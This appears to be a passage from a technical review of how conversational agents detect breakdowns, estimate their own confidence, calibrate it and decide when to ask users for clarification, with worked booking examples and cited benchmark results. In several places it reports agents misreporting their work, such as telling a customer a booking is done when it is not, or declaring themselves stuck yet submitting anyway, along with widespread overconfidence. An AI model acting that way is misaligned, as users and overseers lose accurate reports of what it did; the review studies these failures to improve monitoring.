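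The clearest evidence for using the voice to detect trouble comes from business calls. *Multimodal Contextual Dialogue Breakdown Detection for Conversational AI Models*, by Miah, Schnaithmann and colleagues at Infinitus Systems (2024), studies calls the company's agent makes to insurance companies to check whether a patient's medication is covered. The employees who answer rarely swear or complain outright, so their tone and timing may be more informative than their words. When the cause of a breakdown was clear, the agent had usually gone silent, interrupted the other speaker or skipped a required step.

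The researchers collected 1,689 calls in which a person had to step in and marked the turn where that became necessary, so a model that detects these turns is predicting when to hand off the call. Their system, MultConDB, converts the transcript and sound of each turn into two sets of numbers, combines them, and considers the current turn together with the few before it. It also receives the agent's prediction of the speaker's intent. On 170 test calls, it reached a precision of 66%, a recall of 73% and an F1 of 69.27%, compared with an F1 of 57.61% for the best text-only model.

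Much of MultConDB's gain of nearly 12 points may come from how it handles earlier turns rather than from sound. Another model that used both sound and text scored only 59.12%, less than 2 points above the text-only one. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of sound from the effect of handling earlier turns.

An F1 of 69% is more impressive here than it would be on the challenge's chats, because breakdowns are so rare. The scores are consistent with one breakdown per call, which would mean MultConDB found 124 of 170 breakdowns and raised 64 false alarms in 17,690 turns. But every call in the test broke down at some point. If only one call in ten broke down, and the other calls produced false alarms at the same rate, only about one alarm in six would be real.

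For a handoff, the timing of a false alarm also matters. A colleague called in two turns before the call breaks down is there when it happens, but one called in forty turns early may have nothing to do while another call goes wrong without help. Miah and colleagues found that the models with sound tended to raise their first alarm closer to the real breakdown than the text-only models did. The test on BETOLD can't measure this because its monitor reads the whole call before deciding, which is useful for choosing calls to review but too late for transferring one.

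### Language models as judges of satisfaction

A monitor can estimate how satisfied the user is instead of looking for a breakdown. Current language models can read a long conversation and need no special training for this task, but tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they are much worse at judging what a particular user thinks than at judging what onlookers would think.

For *PersTurnBench*, a test presented in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 90 people in China rated 6,474 replies from 1 to 5 while planning trips, meals, gifts and study. Ratings of 3 or less counted as dissatisfied. A small model, Qwen3-8B, judged the replies; it saw the request and the reply but not the user's reaction. With general instructions, its scores correlated with the users' ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21 (1 would be a perfect match), and its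 F1 for dissatisfied turns was between 17% and 30%.

The judge did better when it had the user's ratings from other tasks. The researchers had it compare replies that the user had rated differently and note what raised a reply from a 3 to a 4 or from a 4 to a 5. They also adjusted the scores to the user's habits, since some people hardly ever give a 5. These changes raised the correlation to 0.36 and the F1 to 37%. A method that just reused the user's ratings of similar earlier turns had a correlation of 0.33, so much of the judge's improvement may have come from information about how generously each person rates. Stronger models did somewhat better on a subset of 20 users, but the best F1 was still only 42%.

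It is easier for a model to match an onlooker's judgment of a conversation than the user's own. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people read pairs of conversations and chose the one they thought would satisfy the user more. Two language models agreed with them in 59.0% of cases on average, while the people agreed with each other in 47.4%. People called a tie in 22% of their ratings, and the models seldom did. With ties excluded, the models agreed with people in 76.3% of cases, and people agreed with each other in 65.1%. This shows that the models were good at predicting the typical onlooker's opinion, but none of the ratings came from the users themselves.

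Adapting the method to the task helps too. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) reports relatively poor results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even with a few worked examples. A method that looked for specific behaviour, such as the user thanking the assistant or declining an offer, did better. Chen and colleagues found something similar in coding sessions, which mix conversation with thousands of lines of code and tool output. Language models that read the whole session did poorly. Simpler statistical models did better using 15 features, including the user's sentiment, the number of messages they sent, whether the agent had ignored an instruction, and whether it had pushed code to the shared repository near the end.

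Such a predictor can be useful even if it is too unreliable to decide when to interrupt a particular user. Chen and colleagues wanted to know which version of their agent people preferred, and had few ratings to go on. They estimated average satisfaction as

average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

The weight λ depends on how well the predictions track the ratings, so a useless predictor has almost no influence. Suppose the rated sessions average 4.1 stars, and the predictor's average is 4.0 for those sessions and 3.8 for the unrated ones. With λ at 1, the estimate drops from 4.1 to 3.9. The method narrowed the range of uncertainty by about 40%. It assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike. That was roughly true here, except that people who left ratings had written more messages.

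### Satisfied users with wrong answers

Even a perfect estimate of satisfaction would not reveal when a user is happy with a false answer. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) measured how often satisfaction and success differ. Agents handled retail and airline requests from simulated customers, and a check based mostly on the resulting database determined whether they had completed the task. Three people then rated 150 of the conversations. Two language models, playing a shopper who knew nothing about the task or the agent's tool calls, gave ratings close to theirs. On a larger set of conversations, the researchers compared this shopper with a judge that played a supervisor and could see the task and the tool calls.

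| Who judged | Tasks failed, among conversations rated satisfactory | Tasks failed, among all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Language model as shopper | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Language model as supervisor | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The people's ratings were essentially unrelated to whether the agent had done its job. Given one success and one failure at random, the shopper would score the success higher only about 49% of the time, even though its ratings look slightly better in the table. The supervisor would do so about 73% of the time. In the booking case, an agent may write "You're all set for Friday the 16th" without having changed the ticket. Nothing in the conversation shows the error, but a monitor that can read the airline's record will detect it.

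Real customers might be harder to please than people who read about simulated ones, particularly once a mistake affects their trip. But Bodhwani and colleagues found the same problem in mathematics tutoring, where 38.7% of the conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10 ended in a wrong answer.

Access to tool calls helps a monitor only when there is a record to check. If a user asks a factual question and gets a confident false answer, the monitor can catch the error only if it can answer the question more accurately than the agent did. Potts and Sudhof call this case the confidence trap. Their annotator was a much stronger model than the ones that wrote the conversations, and they point out that nobody monitoring the newest models has this advantage.

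### Errors that show only later

Some errors look harmless until many turns later. If an agent booking a flight settles on the wrong Friday in its second turn, everything it says afterwards can still be coherent, polite and relevant. The error becomes apparent when the traveller mentions a meeting on the day of the flight. A detector that judges each turn using only the earlier turns would not flag the second turn, and the annotators of the breakdown challenge probably wouldn't either.

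Reading further back helps only with some of these. Miah and colleagues report that their calls run to about 100 turns and that early turns can affect the end, yet MultConDB worked best when it attended to only five turns at a time. Their labels do include mistakes that would make a call fail only in its later stages. A monitor can learn to recognise a skipped step that often causes trouble later, but a misunderstanding it hasn't seen before will look like any other turn.

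*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) lists several patterns, taken from Potts and Sudhof, that become visible only over multiple turns. The agent may gradually drift from what the user asked for, contradict an earlier answer without acknowledging the change, or recover only partly after someone notices a problem. For example, it may correct the flight but leave the hotel booked for the wrong week. A monitor that clears its alarm as soon as the agent apologises will miss these partial recoveries.

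## Asking the model how sure it is

The agent has already paid for the change when the traveller's meeting reveals that the Friday was wrong. If the agent could estimate beforehand how likely it is to be right, it could stop and check. There are several ways to get such an estimate, called a self-assessment, without waiting for the user. They differ in how much computation and access to the model they require.

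### Six ways to get an estimate

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. The cheapest self-assessment reuses those probabilities. The harness records the probability of each token the model picked and combines them, often as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ))

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the model had chosen between two equally likely tokens every time. Perplexity takes very little computation, but closed models don't expose all the probabilities that some of these measures need. Perplexity also rises when the model is unsure only about wording. "You now fly on the 16th" and "Your new flight is on Friday 16 October" split the probability between them, so perplexity can be high even when the model is sure of the date. The confidence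 scores that failed in the 2019 chatbot had a similar problem, since small talk allows many good replies.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had the model judge a finished answer instead. The harness gives the model the question and its proposed answer, prompts it to label the answer true or false, and records the probability of "true". Because the reply is a choice between two labels, the probability is no longer split among different wordings of the same answer. This method takes one more short call per answer and still requires access to token probabilities.

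Without that access, the harness can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and large models on command-line tasks, shows the model the task, asks five times for its probability of success and averages the answers. Each estimate takes only a few tokens, but the numbers are coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence often clusters on a few values even after training meant to improve it.

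Sampling needs no probabilities either. The harness puts the same request to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checks how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), compares meanings rather than wordings. A language model sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing. In the simplest version, the entropy is

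H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. Suppose the traveller writes on Wednesday the 7th, so the two possible Fridays are the 9th and the 16th. The harness asks the model eight times which date the traveller means and gets eight different sentences. Six mean the 16th and two mean the 9th, so the entropy is −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25), or about 0.81 bits. If all eight meant the 16th, it would be 0. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 3 bits in both cases.

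Sampling eight answers costs about eight times as much as sampling one. The agent also has to sample plans rather than actions, because it can't repeat an action such as buying a ticket just to compare the results. Sampling misses any error the model makes every time.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one to predict whether a model needs a tool for a task. They had the model attempt 900 tasks without tools and recorded which ones it failed. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to predict these failures from the activations at the last token of each request. Training takes seconds and each reading adds less than a millisecond, but the method requires recorded outcomes and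 access to the model's internals.

Finally, the model can review its own work in a second pass, in the same conversation or a new one. It can open files and look things up before giving a verdict, so the cost depends on how much it checks. In the coding tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary review took about 13 steps and cost $0.23, while a review with instructions to find bugs took about 23 steps and cost $0.52.

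Whatever the method, the builder has to decide what the estimate is about. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning concerns whether the model can solve the question, while confidence afterwards concerns whether one particular answer is right. For agents, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the estimate at each step should be the probability that the whole task will succeed, given what has happened so far. The question of whether the current step is correct often has no clear answer. For example, a booking agent can check the fee and the seats in either order.

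### Calibration and ranking

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far an agent's confidence is from its actual success rate. It sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence and compares the two within each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, accuracy_b is the share of predictions in the bin that were right, and confidence_b is their average confidence. Suppose an agent makes 100 bookings. It states 90% confidence for 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It states 60% confidence for the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

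AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 100 bookings have an AUROC of only 0.58, because 15 of the 31 failures had the higher confidence and 24 of the 69 successes had the lower one.

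The operator can now correct the agent's overconfidence by replacing every 90% with 75%. The ECE drops to 0, so the agent is perfectly calibrated. But the AUROC is still 0.58 because the bookings are ranked in the same order, so the agent is no better at picking out the ones it got wrong.

Kaddour and colleagues found almost exactly this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. After they applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, the ECE of the model's reviews of its finished work fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but their AUROC was only 0.58. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that agents' stated confidence can help rank cases but needs recalibration before anyone treats it as a probability. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure),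 combines calibration and ranking ability in one number, which makes it harder to see which is lacking.

### Overconfidence on long tasks

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether agents can predict their own success by giving three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success either before the first agent attempted the task or after reading the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). The second agent could read files but not run tests.

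| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC with instructions to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The average predictions were at least twice the real success rates, and they ranked the tasks not much better than chance. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the AUROC rows could be noise. Still, for all three models, the ordinary review ranked the tasks slightly worse than the estimate made without seeing any solution. A plausible patch may distract the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, a browser needed a new dark-mode setting. The first estimate was 45%, because the agent wasn't sure of the setting's exact internal name. After reading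 a patch whose logic seemed sound, the reviewer put the chance of success at 82%, but the patch failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made its estimates less overconfident. For a fix to the book catalogue Open Library, the ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that a neat one-line change was correct. The bug-finding reviewer found that a later function would still leave out the new field, and estimated 25%. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instructions lowered estimates for good and bad patches about equally, which recalibration could have done with less compute. For the other two models, estimates fell further on bad patches than on good ones, but the sample is too small to be sure.

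Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% when a run was a quarter done to 17% when it was three-quarters done, and it fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would have interrupted people during runs that were going to succeed anyway.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found a much stronger signal in research tasks, but only at the end of a run. They tested five open models on questions that require long web searches or expert knowledge, and had the agent state its confidence at every step. The AUROC of stated confidence averaged 0.85 at the last step. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60. The agents often switched from one line of search to another, on average 8.5 times per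 run on the hardest web-search benchmark, and their early confidence mostly concerned searches they later dropped. In one run, an agent looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador changed its search twice while its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. Its confidence rose to 95% once it had found the right man.

The final confidence was still too high, averaging 65% against a success rate of about 31%, but it was useful for choosing which answers to check. When Li and colleagues flagged every finished run with a confidence below 90%, 88% of the flagged runs had failed, and the flags caught 76% of all failures. The same threshold applied halfway through flagged nearly every run, and 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs.

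Stated confidence also compared well with methods that require running a task several times. Li and colleagues ran every task eight times with two of the models and calculated ten measures of agreement, including two versions of semantic entropy. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC on both web-search benchmarks. The simple form of semantic entropy did better on the expert questions, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.82 compared with 0.76 and 0.74.

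On command-line coding tasks, stated confidence was already informative halfway through. Its AUROC for three models was 0.66 to 0.78 at that point and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that coding agents' commands have lasting effects, so the agents change direction less. These results look much better than those of Kaddour and colleagues, who also studied coding. One likely reason is that the command-line agents could run their code and see what happened, while the reviewers in Kaddour's study could only read code.

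A more capable model isn't necessarily better calibrated. In August 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* tested Gemini 3.1 Pro as an agent on 300 questions and found it overconfident at every step. Its calibration error was 0.248, about twice the 0.125 of an open model with 32 billion parameters that got fewer of the same questions right. A builder who switches to a stronger model therefore has to measure calibration again.

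Confidence can also be estimated from the whole record of a run. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) extract features of how the run developed and how stable its steps were, then train a simple model to predict success. They report better calibration and discrimination than strong alternatives on eight benchmarks. Because this method uses the complete run, it suits a final check better than an early warning.

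### What reasoning and preference training do to confidence

Comparisons between models suggest that reasoning improves self-assessment. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual chance of being right in five reasoning models from 2025, and 0.48 in the other models. But reasoning models also differ from the others in training and ability, so the gap may not be due to reasoning alone.

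*Beyond Calibration* (2026) runs a cleaner test, comparing the same model's confidence before and after it solves a problem. Solving the problem first often improved calibration for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On logic problems, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which a larger reasoning budget made models more overconfident. More reasoning can apparently increase a model's confidence in a wrong answer, so it is not a safe substitute for checking.

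Much of the overconfidence seems to come from the later stages of training. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, tends to be fairly well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that even base models with under a billion parameters were fairly well calibrated about the meanings of their answers, as long as they answered without reasoning first. Further training on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers can break this calibration.

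Preference training usually relies on reward models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes evidence that these reward models favour confident answers whether or not they are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that benchmarks also encourage confident answers, because most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model with a 20% chance of guessing right scores 0.2 points on average if it guesses and zero if it says it doesn't know.

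Models are sometimes underconfident. In one test that allowed a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% confidence but were right 92.0% of the time, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The paper attributes this to stated confidence varying too little with difficulty. Such a model will ask for help too often on easy tasks and too rarely on hard ones if the confidence threshold for asking is the same for both.

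### Finding errors in its own work

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Some earlier successes at self-correction had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, but an agent in use doesn't have that answer.

It remained unclear whether the models were unable to recognise their errors or just didn't correct them. To find out, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and let the model continue. The blind spot is

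1 − (success rate with the error in the model's answer) / (success rate with the same error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, the blind spot is 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. One model corrected a user who claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, but didn't correct the same claim in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%, so these models could fix many errors they otherwise left in place. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples that hardly ever show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Reasoning models learn from text full of such corrections, and their blind spot was small or negative.

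So reasoning models have overcome part of the weakness reported in 2023. But tests with planted errors don't measure how often models overlook real ones. When Tsui showed models their own real errors as if the user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Models may be unable to recognise most of their real errors, whoever seems to have written them.

A model can also be too lenient when it rates work it has finished. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches for software problems and rated their correctness from 0 to 10. When a patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it gave the rating in the same response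 as the patch. It fell mainly because the models rated faulty patches higher.

The bias depended mainly on whether the code appeared in the model's own part of the conversation. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, and larger reasoning budgets didn't consistently help. A builder can easily avoid the bias by having the model review its work in a fresh conversation.

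A fresh conversation doesn't guarantee a good review, though. The ordinary reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues tested also started fresh, and their AUROC was below 0.6. The two studies used different coding tasks, and faulty patches may be harder to recognise in the more difficult benchmark. Where possible, an agent should get the outside feedback that was missing in 2023. A failed software test, or the airline's record of the booking, is better evidence than a second opinion from the same model.

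### Judging correctly and acting wrongly

An accurate self-assessment helps only if the agent acts on it. The best evidence on this concerns tool use, which resembles asking a person for help because in both cases the agent has to recognise that it can't do the task alone.

Sun and colleagues created When2Tool, a benchmark of tasks that range from ones a model can do unaided to ones it can't. A model doesn't need a calculator for 20 + 20 but does for arithmetic with trillions, and it can name the capital of France but has to look up an invented country. The models used tools too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Instructions to use tools sparingly removed necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. When Llama-3.3-70B was told to consider first whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%, because it wrote that it would call a tool and then didn't.

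Yet the probe could predict from the activations which tasks needed a tool, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 for six models. The researchers used its prediction to write the first sentence of the model's response, which said either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points. They also compared the probe with other self-assessments, using Qwen3-4B. At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe led to 90.4% accuracy, compared with 87.1% if they instead used the model's probability of answering "no" when asked whether it could manage without tools. No threshold on the model's stated confidence gave close to that number of calls, because at least two fifths of the tasks had exactly the same score.

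The paper's title claims that agents "already know" when to call tools, which is stronger than the evidence supports. The probe learned from 900 recorded successes and failures, and the model itself had no such training. The probe may partly detect how difficult a task looks. A probe trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the original at a similar number of calls. When the researchers applied the original probe to ordinary factual questions without retraining it, its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80.

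A second benchmark compares the tools models list for a task with the tools they use. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. In the judgement condition, the model could only list the tools it would need, while in the action condition it carried out the task and could use any tools. The score for each task is the number of tools in both the model's set and the correct set, divided by the number in either. If a task needs no tools, the model scores 1 for choosing none and 0 otherwise. Each cell below gives the average score for judgement and then for action, in percent.

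| Model | All steps need tools | Some steps need tools | No tools needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97 / 81 | 86 / 37 | 94 / 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 / 94 | 86 / 50 | 68 / 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning | 99 / 93 | 51 / 44 | 29 / 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 98 / 96 | 62 / 56 | 45 / 14 |
| Qwen3-235B without reasoning | 99 / 57 | 53 / 44 | 8 / 45 |

In 39% of the tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5 correctly judged that none was needed and then used one anyway. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 45% of these tasks correctly, up from 29%, but its actions got worse. Qwen3-235B did the opposite of GPT-5, listing tools for 92% of these tasks and then managing without any in 45% of them. Some of the extra calls may have been harmless double-checks. The labels for which tools were unnecessary also came from a language model, although people agreed with about 90% of them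 in a sample.

Agents can fail in the same way when they need a person's help, for example by saying they are stuck and submitting their work anyway. A builder therefore has to test what the agent does as well as what it says about itself. The harness can also enforce the decision instead of relying on the model to act on its own estimate. It does this when the probe writes the opening sentence.

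### Doubt about the world, the user and the words

The right response to a low confidence estimate depends on what the agent is unsure about. If it doesn't know whether there is a free seat on the 16th, it is uncertain about the world and should check the airline's system, since the traveller probably can't answer. If it doesn't know which Friday the traveller means, it is uncertain about intent and should ask the traveller or check something that shows their plans, such as a calendar. If it is only choosing between "Done" and "You're all set", it is uncertain about wording and should pick either one.

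Most confidence measures mix these kinds of uncertainty together. Perplexity rises with all of them. Semantic entropy removes most of the uncertainty about wording, but the 0.81 bits in the booking example could come from an ambiguous request or from a model that is bad at working out dates. A stated confidence of 60% doesn't reveal the cause either.

The harness can separate uncertainty about the traveller's intent from other uncertainty by rewriting the request, once with "Friday the 9th" and once with "Friday the 16th", and sampling several plans for each version. If the model now produces the same plan every time for each date, the original plans differed because the request was ambiguous, and asking the traveller which Friday they meant would resolve it. If the plans for a single date still vary, for example in which fee they apply, asking about the date won't be enough.

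With eight samples for each date, this check adds sixteen calls to the original eight. It works only if the first eight samples include both readings. If the model takes "next Friday" to mean the 16th all eight times, the entropy is 0 and nothing triggers the harness to try the 9th, even though some travellers would mean that date.

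## Deciding whether to ask: weighing a question against a mistake

Once the agent has an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, it still has to decide whether that is likely enough to bother someone. A 20% chance of choosing the wrong Friday justifies a question if the airline charges for every change, but perhaps not if the traveller can reverse the change for free. The decision depends on four quantities:

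- p, the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong
- L, the cost of the mistake if it is
- c, the cost of asking, including the time and patience of the person who answers
- q, the chance that the answer settles the matter

If the agent proceeds, its expected cost is pL. If it asks, it pays c for certain, and the mistake can still happen when the answer doesn't settle the matter, so the expected cost is c + (1 − q)pL. Asking is cheaper when

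c + (1 − q)pL < pL

which rearranges to

p > c / (qL)

The right-hand side is the asking threshold. The agent should ask when its chance of error is above it.

For the booking, let the nuisance of one short question be c = 1, and suppose a wrong date would bother the traveller as much as fifty such questions, so L = 50. The agent estimates a 0.2 chance that the date is wrong and a 0.9 chance that a reply will settle it. The threshold for asking is then 1 / (0.9 × 50), or about 0.022, and 0.2 is far above it. The expected nuisance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 2 if the agent asks and 0.2 × 50 = 10 if it proceeds without asking.

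A vague question lowers q, which raises the threshold. If the agent writes "Could you clarify?" and the traveller is likely to reply "next Friday, as I said", q might be only 0.3, and the threshold triples to 0.067. The agent should still ask, but a better question would be worth three times as much.

### When the mistake can be undone

Now suppose the airline allows free changes until midnight, so the harm from a wrong date is only 2, for the trouble of writing one more message and checking the result. The threshold rises to 1 / (0.9 × 2), or about 0.56. With p still at 0.2, the agent should proceed and state its assumption: "I've moved you to Friday the 16th. You can change this for free until midnight."

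The statement matters because a mistake is cheap to undo only if the traveller notices it in time. If the traveller notices with probability r, and undoing the change costs k, the average cost of a mistake is

rk + (1 − r)L

| Booking, with p = 0.2 | Average cost of a mistake | Threshold | Expected cost of asking | Expected cost of proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The airline charges for changes | 50 | 0.022 | 2 | 10 |
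| Free to change, and the traveller always notices | 2 | 0.56 | 1.04 | 0.4 |
| Free to change, but the traveller misses one mistake in ten | 6.8 | 0.16 | 1.14 | 1.36 |

In the last row, the agent should ask after all. With these values, proceeding is better only if the traveller would catch a wrong date at least 93% of the time. Users often let failures pass without objecting, so an agent shouldn't rely on its user to notice a mistake unless the agent has made it easy to see.

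### When the agent could also do nothing

The booking agent has a request to fulfil, so it must either ask or act. A program that offers help unprompted can also do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) discusses this case using LookOut, a Microsoft Research program for scheduling meetings. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the program can take the next step. LookOut estimates the probability that the user wants a meeting scheduled, then compares the expected utility of doing nothing, asking the user and acting. This comparison gives two probability thresholds. LookOut does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

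As a made-up example, suppose a program gets a penalty of 10 for failing to help a user who wants a meeting, 20 for opening the calendar for a user who doesn't, and 3 for asking. Asking is better than doing nothing when the probability that the user wants a meeting is above 0.3, and acting is better than asking when it is above 0.85. If the penalty for asking were 7, the interruption would be bad enough that guessing is better at any level of uncertainty, so the program would do nothing when the probability was below two thirds and act when it was above.

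### Working out what a question is worth

A real request can have many meanings, and the agent may have several questions to choose from. The general form of the asking rule handles this by calculating the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do with an answer than without one. Decision theorists worked out the idea in the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language agents as follows:

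1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. For each candidate question, it predicts how likely each answer is and how that answer would change those probabilities.
3. The agent calculates the expected result of its best action with and without the answer. The difference is the question's value.
4. It asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, or acts if no question is worth its cost.

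In the booking case with L = 50, asking about the date cuts the expected loss by 9, from 10 to 1, while the question itself adds a loss of 1. With one question and one possible mistake, the calculation reduces to the asking rule above.

A common alternative is to ask the question expected to remove the most uncertainty, but this can pick the wrong question. For example, a traveller booking the last seat on a flight may be equally likely to prefer a window or an aisle seat. Asking about seats would remove 1 bit of uncertainty, while settling a date that is 80% likely to be right would remove only 0.72 bits. This method would therefore choose the seat question, which is worth nothing because the answer can't change the booking.

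Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each task and cost. The table shows how Gemini did on a mixture of two tasks, guessing an animal for a reward of 1 and diagnosing a disease for a reward of 10.

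| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative | What the alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asked |

The best alternative changes with the penalty for asking, so an agent with a fixed confidence threshold will ask too much or too little when the penalty changes. But the rule lost when the penalty was high. At a penalty of 0.20, an agent that never asked would have scored 0, so the questions the rule chose gained less on average than the penalty for asking them. The model evidently overestimated their value. Its probabilities were also less well calibrated for diseases than for animals, and every later step of the calculation depends on them.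 The agents chose from prepared questions with a fixed set of answers, which made the answers easier to predict than in an open conversation.

### Counting on the user's correction

Most such rules treat the agent's action as the end of the conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method, REVOIR, compares two sequences of events. In one, the agent asks, gets an answer and acts. In the other, it acts at once and the user either accepts the result or corrects it, which also gives the agent information. A language model proposes several things the user might mean, simulates the user's responses under each of them, and scores the likely results. The agent asks only if the first sequence scores better after subtracting a penalty for reading and writing the messages.

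REVOIR was tested on ambiguous questions, with another model simulating the user. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, the agent using REVOIR asked fewer questions, and its total number of questions and corrections fell, while the total rose with every other method. A version that chose questions by how much uncertainty they would remove was about as accurate as REVOIR when the conversation ended with the agent's answer. But with GPT-5.4-mini, this version and another that asked until its uncertainty was low enough needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

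In a second test, an agent cooked meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked did about 6 points worse than REVOIR. Its score therefore can't be treated as an upper limit on performance, perhaps because an agent also has to use the answers well.

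Giving a model more time to reason did not replace the calculation. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer. All of these users were simulated. A real traveller may ignore a wrong date, correct it angrily or book elsewhere, and the simulated corrections don't account for those reactions.

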